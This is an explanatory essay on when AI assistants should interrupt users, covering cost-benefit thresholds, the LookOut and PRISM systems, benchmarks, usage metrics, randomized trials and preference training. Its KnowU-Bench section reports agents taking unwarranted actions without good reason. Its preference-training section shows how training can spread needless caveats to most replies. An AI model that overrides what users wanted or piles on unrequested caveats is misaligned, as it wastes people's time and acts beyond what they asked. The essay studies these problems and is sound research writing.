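A month later, the apprentice has a job at the shop and the invoices go wrong again. The settings still include his instruction to ask questions first, but he gave it for a course, so the assistant should now answer him directly or at least let him skip the question with one click. If either user is about to run a test on the live database, the assistant should interrupt immediately.

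## How can an assistant decide whether to speak?

Deciding to warn the user about the live database is easy because so much is at stake. Most other messages could either save her a minute or two or waste half a minute, and the assistant can't be sure which. It can still estimate whether speaking would save her time on average.

Suppose the assistant suspects that the programmer is looking for the extra cent in the wrong function. The decision depends on four quantities:

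- p, the chance that she needs the message
- B, the time it saves her if she does
- C, the time the interruption costs her in either case
- F, the extra time she loses if she doesn't need it, for instance in working out that the advice doesn't apply

If she needs the message, she gains B − C. If she doesn't, she loses C + F. Her average gain is

p(B − C) − (1 − p)(C + F)

and this is above zero when

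p > (C + F)/(B + F)

Suppose B is 120 seconds and F is 20 seconds. An interruption between two steps of her search takes 10 seconds of her time, so the assistant should speak if p is above 30/140, or 0.21. An interruption in the middle of a step takes 40 seconds, because she also has to find her place again, and the threshold rises to 60/140, or 0.43. If the message would save her eight hours of repairs instead of two minutes, the mid-step threshold falls to about 1 in 480.

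If the assistant puts p at 0.3, it should hold the message until she finishes the step. On average, she would lose 18 seconds if it spoke immediately and save 12 if it waited for the breakpoint. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) call this bounded deferral because the system holds a message only for a limited time. The time is limited because advice becomes less useful as it is delayed. If the message would save her only 60 seconds by the time she reaches the breakpoint, the threshold rises to 0.375, and the assistant should drop the message.

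### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This reasoning goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which assigns a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the system acts and whether the user has the goal in question. The system should act when the user is likely enough to have the goal that acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth zero whether or not the user has the goal, this rule gives the same threshold as the formula above.

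Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read each e-mail a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the chance that the person wanted to schedule something. It initially learned to do this from 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the person, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Letting the assistant ask the programmer whether she wants a hint adds a second threshold. The question interrupts her for the same 10 seconds. If she says yes, answering and waiting take another 15 seconds, but if she says no, she avoids the 20 seconds she would have spent on irrelevant advice.

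| Choice | If she needs help | If she doesn't | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | Below 0.10 |
| Ask whether she wants a hint | Gains 95 seconds | Loses 10 seconds | 0.10 to 0.57 |
| Give the hint | Gains 110 seconds | Loses 30 seconds | Above 0.57 |

An interruption in the middle of a step sets her back 40 seconds, which raises the lower threshold from 0.10 to 0.38. The upper threshold stays at 0.57 because a question breaks her concentration as much as a hint does. The assistant should therefore stay silent more often when she is busy, but her being busy is no reason to ask before giving a hint.

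Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the situation. An unwanted action disrupts people more when they are deeply focused on another task, and less when they have a large screen where the calendar doesn't cover their work. Someone in a hurry is harmed more if help doesn't come, so the system should act on weaker evidence. LookOut also delayed its offers to give people time to read. Horvitz timed several users and found that the delay they wanted grew with message length, then levelled off. Users could change the values or set the two thresholds themselves. If they didn't answer a question, LookOut apologized and disappeared.

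These are sensible courtesies, and the assistants of 2026 could copy most of them. Horvitz doesn't report whether LookOut saved anybody time, though.

### What people would pay to be left alone

To use the rule, an assistant needs a figure for the cost of an interruption. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid one. The answer depends on what the person is doing, which the system can only guess, so it takes an average weighted by probability:

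expected cost = sum of (chance of each state × price of an interruption in that state)

Suppose the programmer would pay $2 to avoid a panel when she is concentrating hard, 50 cents when she is moderately busy and 10 cents when she is idle. If the system estimates the probabilities of these states at 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected cost of showing the panel is $1.36. She would pay less to avoid a quieter alert, so the same method can also help choose between a chime and a silent thumbnail.

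Horvitz and Apacible built models for two people from five hours of office work each. They recorded computer activity, calendar entries, sounds in the room, and whether the person was facing the screen. Each person then watched a video of the sessions and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. The models learned to predict these ratings.

| Information the model used | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
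|---|---|---|
| None (always guessing the commonest level) | 53% | 37% |
| Computer activity | 64% | 60% |
| Computer activity and calendar | 69% | 63% |
| Computer activity, camera and microphone | 69% | 63% |
| Everything | 73% | 64% |

The model would probably be less accurate on recordings from a new day. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second pieces and tested the model on a random 15% of them. The first person's level changed only about every minute and a half, so for nearly every test piece, the training data included nearby pieces with the same label.

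Horvitz and Apacible also tested each person's model on the other person. The models were right 28% and 32% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people together was right 55% of the time for the first person, hardly better than guessing, and 66% for the second. An assistant that ships with one fixed estimate of C could therefore be badly wrong for many of its users.

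### PRISM

The most direct recent attempt to apply such a rule to language models comes from Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. Their system estimates two probabilities, that the user needs help and that the user would accept an offer of it. These can differ a good deal. A programmer may need help and refuse it because she is concentrating, or accept a set of tests that she doesn't need. PRISM works in four steps:

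1. The model quickly estimates both probabilities from what the user has been doing.
2. It calculates how likely acceptance has to be, given the need and the costs of a false alarm and of a miss (staying silent when help was wanted).
3. If its estimate of acceptance is within 0.1 of that threshold, it reasons about the case again, more slowly.
4. It speaks if acceptance is at or above the threshold.

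The threshold in the second step is

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + chance of need × cost of a miss)

Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. If the programmer is 90% likely to need help, the assistant should speak when acceptance is at least 36% likely. If the chance of need is only 20%, acceptance has to be at least 71% likely. The assistant would therefore make an offer with a 50% chance of acceptance in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, a 65% chance of acceptance is close enough to the threshold to trigger the slower reasoning.

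The formula assigns no cost to an accepted offer, although the user still has to read it and find her place again. A developer can correct this by adding C to the cost of a false alarm and subtracting it from the cost of a miss. If need is certain, the corrected formula gives the threshold from the start of this section.

Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,800 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether the user needed help and would have accepted it.

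| Model | Share of wanted help it offered | Share of its offers that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 74% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 99% | 23% |

Fu and colleagues call the last column the false-alarm rate. It doesn't measure the share of quiet moments that the model interrupted, which would matter more to someone who works with an assistant running all day. The comparison models are now old, and the 22.78% reduction in false alarms given in the abstract doesn't match any comparison in the main results. But human judges also found fewer unwanted offers from PRISM than from DeepSeek-R1 (26% against 30%).

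The model used the slower reasoning only near the threshold, in about 11% of cases. With this approach, 21% of its offers were unwanted, compared with 25% when it always reasoned slowly and 29% when it never did. It is odd that reasoning slowly about a few cases worked better than doing so for all of them, and some of the advantage is probably luck, because Fu and colleagues got about 25 or 26% with both a slightly narrower margin and a slightly wider one. The saving in computing is more convincing. The slowest 5% of replies took at least 196 milliseconds, compared with 312 when the model always reasoned slowly.

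Estimating whether the user needed help mattered more than estimating whether they would accept it. When PRISM used only the acceptance estimate, 62.5% of its offers were unwanted, because people often accept suggestions that come at a bad time. When it used only the need estimate, 29% were unwanted. A company that trains its assistant to make offers people accept could therefore end up with one that interrupts far too often.

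There is also some doubt about which rule PRISM followed. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues invert a fraction in the derivation and write that all reported results use this version, which would make the assistant more reluctant to speak the more the programmer needed help. But when they weighted false alarms more heavily relative to misses, the model made fewer unwanted offers and missed more of the wanted ones, which fits the correct formula but not the inverted one. The results are decent evidence that this kind of training reduces unneeded offers, but weaker evidence for the formula.

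Nobody used PRISM while working, so the results don't measure time saved or lost. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may overlook the strain of being interrupted during deep concentration. They also want fixed safeguards so that the calculation never suppresses a critical security warning.

### When users switch the assistant off

The rule treats each message separately, but a needless message can also make the user less willing to read the next one. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) includes this effect in a partially observable decision model. The assistant plans a series of decisions whose outcomes depend on how willing the user still is to follow its advice. It can't observe that willingness, so it has to infer it from whether the user gets things right.

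In their simulation, the user makes a decision at each step. The user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always correct, but it helps only if the user follows it. Each piece of advice that the user didn't need reduces the chance that they follow advice by 30%. Advice that prevents a mistake, or a mistake the user makes without advice, raises that chance by 30% of the difference between its current value and 100%.

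Someone who at first follows all of an assistant's advice would follow only 17% of it after five needless messages. If they then face an unfamiliar situation, they have a 42% chance of getting it right, even though the assistant knows the answer.

Simulated users made 91% of decisions correctly over 100 steps when the assistant planned ahead, 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The planning assistant did better mainly by staying quiet in familiar situations. In further simulations, its advantage over constant advice was usually smaller, about three percentage points with the standard settings. The advantage disappeared when users were right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because they then needed help often enough that the assistant should always give it.

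All these users were simulated, and Steyvers and Mayer assume that advice takes no time to read. Their model leaves out C and counts only the help that users lose later by ignoring the assistant. The simple rule includes C but leaves out this later loss. A designer could combine the two by adding the later loss to F. For example, if each needless message adds one percentage point to the chance that the programmer switches the assistant off, and the assistant would have saved her another hour that month, F increases by 36 seconds and the threshold at a breakpoint rises from 0.21 to 0.375.

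People switch off assistants that interrupt them too much. In *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, Mayer and Steyvers (2025) had 198 people judge which column of a moving grid produced the most black squares. Some had no AI, some could request advice, and others got pop-ups on every trial, on a random half or on the hardest half. The researchers deliberately made the assistant annoying. Its pop-ups made people wait six seconds before they could respond, and the advice took six more to load. The advice was right 80% of the time.

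People were more likely to turn the assistant off after frequent recent pop-ups, and more likely to turn it back on when the trials were hard. But *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports that they were slow to turn it back on even when the advice would clearly have helped. This supports the idea that an assistant can lose its chance to be useful. It also suggests that the simulation is too optimistic, because simulated users regain interest after just a few mistakes.

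The groups with AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than the group without it, which isn't surprising given the delays. They also relied on the advice too much on easy trials and too little on hard ones, so an assistant that waits for a request will miss some of the cases where it could help most. Neither report tests the planned policy with people, so its advantage has been shown only in simulation.

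### Guessing the numbers

The calculation is simple, but an assistant rarely knows the values it needs. Suppose it assumes that an interruption delays the programmer by 10 seconds when the true figure is 40. At p = 0.3, it will speak because it expects to save her 12 seconds on average, but it will actually delay her by an average of 18. It will repeat this mistake whenever the situation recurs, and its own calculation will not reveal the error.

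Probabilities are hard to estimate too. If a model is well calibrated, help is needed in about 70% of the cases where it estimates a 70% chance of need. PRISM's estimates of need were off by 21.5 percentage points on average before Fu and colleagues corrected them and by 12 points afterwards, which is still large when the threshold is 0.21. With an untrained model, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 worked better than a threshold based on the estimated need, so a sophisticated rule can do worse than a simple one if its inputs are poor.

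In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) studied a seemingly easier problem. They tested whether several leading models could detect when a person had completed each step of a physical task, so that an assistant could give the next instruction without being asked. The models were given recordings of people doing tasks such as assembling a pin-back button. Results varied widely with the model and the prompt, and no combination was clearly best. The researchers concluded that the models would have to improve a good deal before it made sense to try such an assistant with users.

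Choosing which messages to send also introduces a bias. If an assistant considers a hundred possible remarks and sends the few with the highest estimated benefit, it will tend to pick ones whose benefit it has overestimated. An assistant that considers more remarks should therefore require a higher estimated benefit before sending one.

Users also differ in how much help they need. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that learned to infer how quickly a user forgets things. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and gave more hints to those with moderately poor memories. These users were also simulated, and a real person's need for help may change within a day.

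An assistant can learn how much an interruption disrupts someone by asking them. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* describes a system that asked people from time to time during a training period how interruptible they were, but each question was itself an interruption. This method also works only if people know how much interruptions disrupt them, and those doing the jigsaw in Conard and Marsh's experiment lost several minutes without being much bothered.

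### Dollars, seconds and stress

An assistant can compare B and C only if they are in the same unit, and researchers have used several. Horvitz and Apacible used dollars. *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2006) used the resumption lag in seconds. Zhang and colleagues assign an agent's questions a cost score with no unit.

Converting between them isn't straightforward. If the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, a 40-second interruption costs 67 cents, but she might pay $2 to avoid it. The extra $1.33 could reflect irritation or lost flow, which the 40 seconds don't measure, or she could be overestimating the harm. Some benefits are even harder to convert, such as a correct invoice for a customer who never learns that it was nearly wrong.

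Whoever sets these values decides how often the assistant speaks. A company that profits from use could set B high and C low and still truthfully say that its assistant interrupts only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Horvitz's approach of letting users set the thresholds partly addresses this. Few people could say what p should be, but they could choose between "only if it's serious" and "whenever you might be right".

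### The price of watching

Better estimates usually require more information about the user. In Horvitz and Apacible's experiment, adding a camera and microphone to a model that already used computer activity and the calendar raised accuracy by four percentage points for one person and one point for the other. That is a small gain for being filmed and recorded at work. The programmer's editor could get much of the necessary information from her typing and from when she saves a file or runs a test.

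Estimating the benefit may require even more intrusion than estimating the cost. To know that she is looking for an extra cent, the assistant might have to read her messages and the customers' complaints. She could avoid this by typing a sentence about her goal. According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang et al., 2026) treats privacy as one of the costs of acting, alongside interruption, misunderstanding and overreach. Including privacy is right in principle, but it adds another quantity that nobody knows how to express in seconds.

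### Two literatures

An's survey of always-on assistants is organized around the same rule. It describes a gap between older interruption research and current agents in what counts against speaking. Some recent researchers add social awkwardness to false alarms and mental load, and others add computing, but nobody combines all four.

PRISM, for example, penalizes false alarms and computing, using almost the same rule as Horvitz's 1999 paper. PRISM cites classic work on decisions under uncertainty but not that paper. Steyvers and Mayer, however, build on Horvitz's paper explicitly, Zhang and colleagues cite it, and *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests the timing of AI contributions to group chats, traces the whole question back to it.

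An thinks the main obstacle is evaluation. Health apps on phones already learn when to send a prompt. They randomly send or withhold one at each possible moment, then compare what people do next using a validated measure. An exercise app might count the steps someone takes in the following half hour. A general assistant has no comparable measure, so developers have no agreed reward for training its timing. An proposes a benchmark that includes an explicit penalty for interrupting, and has tried its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled recordings. For the programmer, the closest equivalent to a step count would be the time until customers get correct invoices, which her editor doesn't record.

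## Which measurements would reveal the cost?

Companies already record a lot about how people use their assistants, often including the acceptance rate, which is the share of suggestions that users accept. This rate can be high even when an assistant wastes its user's time.

Suppose the programmer's assistant makes 100 suggestions in a week. She accepts 30, and each saves her 60 seconds after subtracting the time she spends reading it. She dismisses the other 70 and loses 30 seconds on each, including the time to find her place again.

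| | Number | Seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | +60 | +1,800 |
| Dismissed | 70 | −30 | −2,100 |
| All suggestions | 100 | | −300 |

If an assistant interrupts a user with 100 suggestions, and she accepts 30 that save her a minute each but spends 30 seconds dismissing each of the others, she loses five minutes overall. If each dismissal took only 10 seconds, she would gain about 18 minutes. To break even, she would have to accept one in three suggestions at 30 seconds per dismissal, but only one in seven at 10 seconds. The acceptance rate therefore means little without the time saved per acceptance and the time lost per dismissal.

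The acceptance rate can also rise while the user loses more time. Suppose the assistant adds 50 trivial suggestions and she accepts 20 of them, saving five seconds each time. Her acceptance rate rises to 33%, but her loss grows from 300 seconds to 1,100.

Anthropic gives companies that use Claude Code a dashboard showing the acceptance rate for its edits, the number of lines accepted, and daily users and sessions. Most of these edits are part of work a developer requested, so they aren't interjections, but the figures have similar gaps. The count of accepted lines leaves out rejected suggestions and doesn't track later deletions. The dashboard can also count merged pull requests, which are sets of changes a team has added to its project. This count is closer to a measure of finished work, but it gives a pull request full of new tests the same weight as one that corrects the invoices.

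### Engagement, session length and satisfaction

Engagement usually means how much people use a product, such as how many messages they send. If the programmer asks what an error message means and goes straight back to her code, she has sent one message. If the reply also offers to write tests and she accepts, she may send four more messages while she reviews them. Her engagement is then five times as high, but she returns to the bug 15 minutes later than she would have without the offer.

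Session length has the same problem. Suppose she would fix the bug in 40 minutes uninterrupted. Ten useless messages at 30 seconds each lengthen the session to 45 minutes, which a company might mistake for growing interest. A short session isn't clearly good either, because she may have given up.

Satisfaction scores don't reflect losses that people fail to notice. Suppose an assistant saves 20 people three minutes each, and they rate it 5 out of 5. It wastes two minutes for each of another 80 people, who don't notice and rate it 4. The average rating is 4.2, but the group has lost 100 minutes overall. The students in Conard and Marsh's jigsaw experiment were much like those 80 people. Ratings also leave out anyone who has already stopped using the assistant.

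Users' self-reports are still worth collecting because they can show irritation that task times can't. The people who answered emails faster when interrupted also felt more stressed, and a company that measured only their speed would have counted the interruptions as a success.

### Charging for time and help

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) measured time and assistance in the same unit by charging money for both. Their 66 participants played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. Players began each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second, plus five cents for every move the AI made for them. The average amount left became their bonus.

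One group of 22 participants had no AI. Another 22 could press a button and choose how many moves the AI would make. The remaining 22 set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in whenever they had been idle for that long. The AI always followed the shortest solution.

All three groups made about equal progress on the puzzles. Players without AI kept more money than those with the timer, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). They also kept more than the button group, by about the same amount, but that difference fell just short of significance. On average, the help didn't earn players enough to cover its cost.

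Players with the timer still rated the AI as more helpful, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.1 in the button group. This difference was significant only when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often players used help or how far they got. Players who used more help also tended to rate it higher. Ratings and use both favored the timer, even though a company looking at money might have left the AI out.

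The prices partly determined this result. An AI move took up to a second, so it cost about six cents, as much as six seconds of the player's own thinking. At one cent per move, the groups with AI might have finished with more money. The timer is also a mild form of interjection, since players chose the delay themselves. No group had an AI that chose when to help, so the experiment can't show what unexpected help would have cost.

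### Asking for a rating

A request for a rating is itself an interjection. Claude Code sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?", which Anthropic's *Data usage* calls "a simple product satisfaction metric". The survey is on by default, and Anthropic records a response even when the user selects "Dismiss". Claude Code may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session's transcript. *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a user's blog post, describes the survey as appearing "mid-flow" and explains how to turn it off.

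Employers can add their own questions. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains how administrators can show staff short survey cards in chat, Cowork or Claude Code.

If a survey takes 15 seconds of someone's time, including the return to work, 1,000 surveys take just over four hours. That time is worth spending to discover that a feature wastes far more. But a company can get a good average from a small sample, and it can wait until the end of a session to ask. Claude Code's users can also lower the probability that the survey appears.

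The survey's timing may also affect the answer. A user may give Claude a low rating because the survey interrupted them in the middle of a step. A dismissal is even harder to interpret, since it could come from a happy user who is busy or an unhappy one who is tired of questions.

### What recent benchmarks score

A benchmark can test an assistant's timing without disturbing anyone's work. PITCH, the benchmark in *When Should AI Chime In?*, uses judgements from people who took part in the conversations it tests. In groups of two to four, 89 people discussed a research topic or planned something such as a trip. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. For each message, they marked the ideal point in the chat, the range of acceptable points, or that it shouldn't appear at all.

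Fifteen AI models then had to place these messages. They matched somebody's ideal point 57.8% of the time when they could read the whole conversation first, but 19.0% of the time when they had to decide live. In the live task, 46.4% of the messages came before anyone would have accepted them, and only 1% came too late. Outsiders who tried the live task did slightly better than the models, placing 23.7% at an ideal point and 39.7% too early.

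The models' written reasoning suggests that they spoke too soon because they almost never considered waiting. In about 93% of their justifications, they argued only that the message was relevant. Seeing the next five turns of the chat raised the live score only to 22.4%.

PITCH hardly tests whether a model can stay silent. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgements were against showing the message, which is unsurprising because people had written the messages to be helpful. It also tests one message at a time, inserted into a finished conversation, so it can't show whether the message would have improved the discussion or how people would have felt about repeated messages.

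Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, studied spoken guidance for physical tasks such as making coffee. They used recordings of a human instructor watching through a camera worn by the learner. They labelled a remark necessary if the learner would otherwise have made a mistake, got stuck or lacked information, and optional if silence would have been equally acceptable. Each remark has its own time window. For unprompted remarks, the window opens at the first sign of need and closes when the remark is no longer useful.

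The score for a necessary remark depends on when in the window it comes. Suppose a learner picks up the wrong part. The first sign of the mistake comes at 0 seconds, the mistake is clear at 10 seconds, and a correction is useless after 30. Under the benchmark's formula, a correct remark scores as follows.

| Time of the remark | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0.30 | The evidence is still weak |
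| 5 seconds | 0.83 | The mistake is likely but not clear |
| 10 seconds | 1.00 | The mistake has just become clear |
| 20 seconds | 0.84 | A short delay does little harm |
| 28 seconds | 0.40 | The remark is almost too late |

Zhao and colleagues fitted this curve to three researchers' ratings of possible moments. It penalizes early remarks, but a system could still score well by talking constantly, since only its necessary remarks count. So they also measured precision, the share of all the system's remarks that were correct and fell within a window. Comparing two versions of their own system shows why both measures are necessary.

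| | Selective version | Talkative version |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted remarks per minute | 1.3 | 14.8 |
| Average score for necessary unprompted remarks | 0.046 | 0.119 |
| Precision of unprompted remarks | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of the learner's speaking time that it talked over | 21% | 75% |

The talkative version repeated itself in more than 60% of its unprompted remarks, but a benchmark that scored only how much each version helped would still have ranked it higher.

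Human instructors had a precision above 83%, while no AI system reached 17%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the time windows come from what the instructors said. The benchmark can count a useful remark as wrong if no instructor happened to make it. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't identify moments when silence is required. In the recordings, instructors said nothing after 70% of completed steps when learners worked at their own pace, but after 22% when the instructor led the task. A rule such as "speak after every step" would therefore suit instructor-led tasks much better than self-paced ones.

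*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scores silence more directly. It tests agents on a simulated phone with 64 tasks that come without instructions. The agent receives the time, the place and the phone owner's past behavior, and has to act, ask or do nothing. For example, it may order coffee when the owner arrives at the office if that is their routine. It fails if it acts without good reason or carries on after the owner has refused.

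Qwen3.5-397B was best at staying silent when it should, doing so in 73.7% of cases, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted in 70.8% of those. Unwarranted actions caused 60% of Claude's failures and missed opportunities caused 20%, though these percentages come from only 20 failures. Newer models have since replaced both Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Scoring silence and action separately is still a good idea, because a single average could hide that an agent does nothing.

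*KnowU-Bench* uses simulated owners, and its silence score gives all unwarranted actions the same weight, so an unnecessary question that takes two seconds to dismiss counts as much as an unwanted lunch order.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) proposes three measures for coding agents but reports no results. Insight Decision Quality is the average score, from 0 to 1, for the agent's choices at every moment when it could have spoken, including moments when it should have stayed silent. The Context Grounding Score measures whether the agent has the right evidence for what it says. Learning Lift is the difference in decision quality between an agent that learns from the developer's feedback and a copy that doesn't.

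In one of the paper's examples, a payment company will retire an old version of its software in two weeks. The agent should say nothing while the only evidence is a release note and the developer is working on something else. It should speak when her work reaches the checkout code and automatic tests begin to show warnings. Unlike acceptance rate, Insight Decision Quality would credit the agent for waiting.

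An average over all moments can hide an agent's failure to speak when it should, though. If silence is correct at 90 moments out of 100, an agent that never speaks scores 0.9. Reporting separate scores for moments that call for silence and moments that call for a message, as *KnowU-Bench* does, would solve this.

### What activity logs can show

The benchmarks score an assistant by comparing its choices with labels. These scores don't estimate the burden on the user, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculate how much attention questions take. To measure how a message affects someone's work, researchers have to observe people who receive it. A code editor could record most signs of an effect, but each could have other causes.

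| Measurement | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to goal | Time from the bug report to correct invoices | A harder bug, meetings or other work |
| Resumption lag | Time from closing the panel to the next scroll or edit | Thinking about the suggestion or the code |
| Errors in the next steps | Undo commands, failed tests and repeated searches | A bad suggestion, or harder code |
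| Abandoned tasks | Unfinished changes that she never returns to | A sensible change of priorities |
| Dismissals | Panels that she closes | Bad timing, or a message she has read and used |
| Switching off | Changes to the assistant's settings | Privacy, price or a better tool |

Time to goal is the most useful of these because it reflects both the time interjections save and the time they take. It works best when a task has a clear end. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier study of 89 patients who filled in health history forms. Unprompted explanations of medical terms reduced completion time by 18% compared with a help button, and patients also reported their symptoms more accurately. The accuracy measure was needed because patients might have finished faster by being careless. The programmer's editor doesn't record when her search for the extra cent ends, but she could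 name the task when she starts and mark it as done when the invoices are right.

Resumption lag is easy to log but can be misread. Luo and colleagues found that players paused after the AI's moves for an average of 4.4 seconds with the button and 5.3 with the timer, a difference that wasn't significant. Players needed some of that time to understand where the AI had moved the cars. A short lag can also mislead, because people in the UNRAVEL experiments often resumed promptly at the wrong step, so researchers should look at lag and errors together.

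Dismissals are weak evidence of whether a message was worth sending, and Bui and Evangelopoulos warn against treating a dismissal as proof that an alert was wrong. Switching the assistant off is stronger evidence, but users do it only after putting up with many messages, and patient users may never do it.

All these measurements need a comparison with similar moments when the assistant said nothing. An assistant often speaks because someone seems stuck, and stuck people make slow progress anyway. If researchers compare the half hour after a message with an ordinary half hour, they may blame the message for a delay caused by the problem the person was already stuck on.

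### Leaving it to chance

Some health apps avoid this problem by sending or withholding prompts at random, a method called a micro-randomized trial. Because the choice is random, people are on average equally stuck whether or not they get a prompt. Each person also provides data from many moments with and without a prompt, so the trial needs fewer people than one that assigns each person to a single group.

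*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains the method with HeartSteps, a walking app that had five decision points a day and counted steps for 30 minutes after each one. In a toothbrushing trial described in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), the software randomly sent or withheld a prompt twice a day for up to 70 days, or up to 140 decisions per person.

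*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used the method with 25 trainee therapists who practised on simulated patients. After each practice, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, typically seven times per student over five weeks. The activity students rated highest combined AI feedback with reflection on particular remarks. It scored 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for general reflection without feedback.

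However, students used strong questions, one of the skills the course taught, less often in the practice after the favourite activity. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying other techniques. The result could also be chance, since the researchers tested four skills. The trial is still a useful warning about ratings, because students rated only 91 of 171 practices, and those ratings didn't predict what they did next. It didn't test interruptions, since students began every practice themselves.

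### A trial for a coding assistant

*The CAST-framework* (2026), a proposal for studying social media use, lists four things that researchers should decide before such a trial. Researchers testing the programmer's assistant might choose the following.

| What to fix in advance | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| The outcome soon after each moment | Whether she finishes a step of the task she named within 30 minutes |
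| The smallest effect worth detecting | A change of 3 percentage points, such as from 40% to 37% |
| Eligible moments per person | Five a day, at least 30 minutes apart |
| The chance that the assistant speaks | One half |

The trial would need about 8,400 moments for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, according to a standard calculation. A hundred developers would supply that many in 17 working days. The calculation treats every moment as independent, so a real trial would need more moments.

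At each eligible moment, the assistant would write its message, then show or withhold it at random. It would log both shown and withheld messages, as Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend, so that researchers could compare similar ones. Researchers should count a message as shown even if the programmer never read it. Otherwise they would be comparing people who had time to read with everyone else.

If people finished a step after 40% of silent moments and 37% of messages, the messages did more harm than good on average. The researchers could check whether the harm came mainly from messages sent mid-step. If so, the assistant should wait for a breakpoint, and if not, it may need better suggestions. Random assignment would also separate the effect of fewer suggestions from the effect of practice, which Al Awad and colleagues couldn't do.

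The 30-minute outcome would still bias the trial towards quick help, because a warning that prevents a fault next month would count only as an interruption. The researchers could reduce this bias by also recording how long the whole task took and whether the fault came back. They would also need to define a finished step so that an accepted set of tests doesn't count as progress on the invoices.

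Comparing single moments can also miss effects that build up. If the programmer learns from Monday's useless messages to ignore the assistant, she will still ignore it on Thursday, regardless of which moments are randomly chosen for messages. Researchers could detect this by randomly assigning some people to weeks with fewer messages. People who switch the assistant off stop contributing data, so later results would come mostly from those who tolerate it.

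Developers in the trial who know that the assistant sometimes withholds messages may open its panel to see what they have missed, just as some office workers checked their e-mail when Iqbal and Horvitz turned off their alerts. These checks would then interrupt developers even while the assistant was silent, so the trial would underestimate the harm that messages do. The results would also apply only to ordinary suggestions, because the assistant should never withhold a warning that a developer is about to damage the live database.

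## How does preference training treat needless interjections?

Preference training rewards whatever raters choose when they compare replies, so it discourages needless interjections only if raters notice how they disrupt the user's work. Raters usually aren't in the middle of a task themselves. The evidence on what they prefer is mixed. Raters slightly favor longer replies, but in some datasets they mark down questions and hedging.

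### From a rater's choice to a trained assistant

Developers show a rater a prompt and two replies, A and B, and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula linking scores to choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, or DPO, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons themselves.)

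Suppose two replies to the programmer's question about an error message differ only in a caveat. If 60% of raters prefer the reply with the caveat, the caveat changes the reply's reward by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the raters were in the middle of debugging, perhaps only 45% would prefer it, and the change would be ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20.

Training can turn this small difference into a large one. Developers usually penalize the assistant for drifting from its original behaviour. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of a caveat by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the assistant adds the caveat to 20% of its replies before training and β is 0.1. At the optimum, it would add the caveat to 94% of replies after training on the first group's choices and to 3% after training on the second's. Real training usually stops short of this optimum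 but pushes in the same direction.

Adding a few busy raters wouldn't change much. If a fifth of raters were busy, 57% would still prefer the caveat, and its reward would be 0.28. Two-thirds would have to be busy before the reward fell to zero. A reward model could learn a separate score for each situation, but only if the conversation showed which one the user was in.

### What a rater's choice leaves out

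Paid raters aren't in the middle of a task such as fixing a bug, and they read both replies anyway, so they probably underestimate how much a caveat burdens users. This is an inference, since researchers don't seem to have compared raters' choices with those of people in the middle of the same task.

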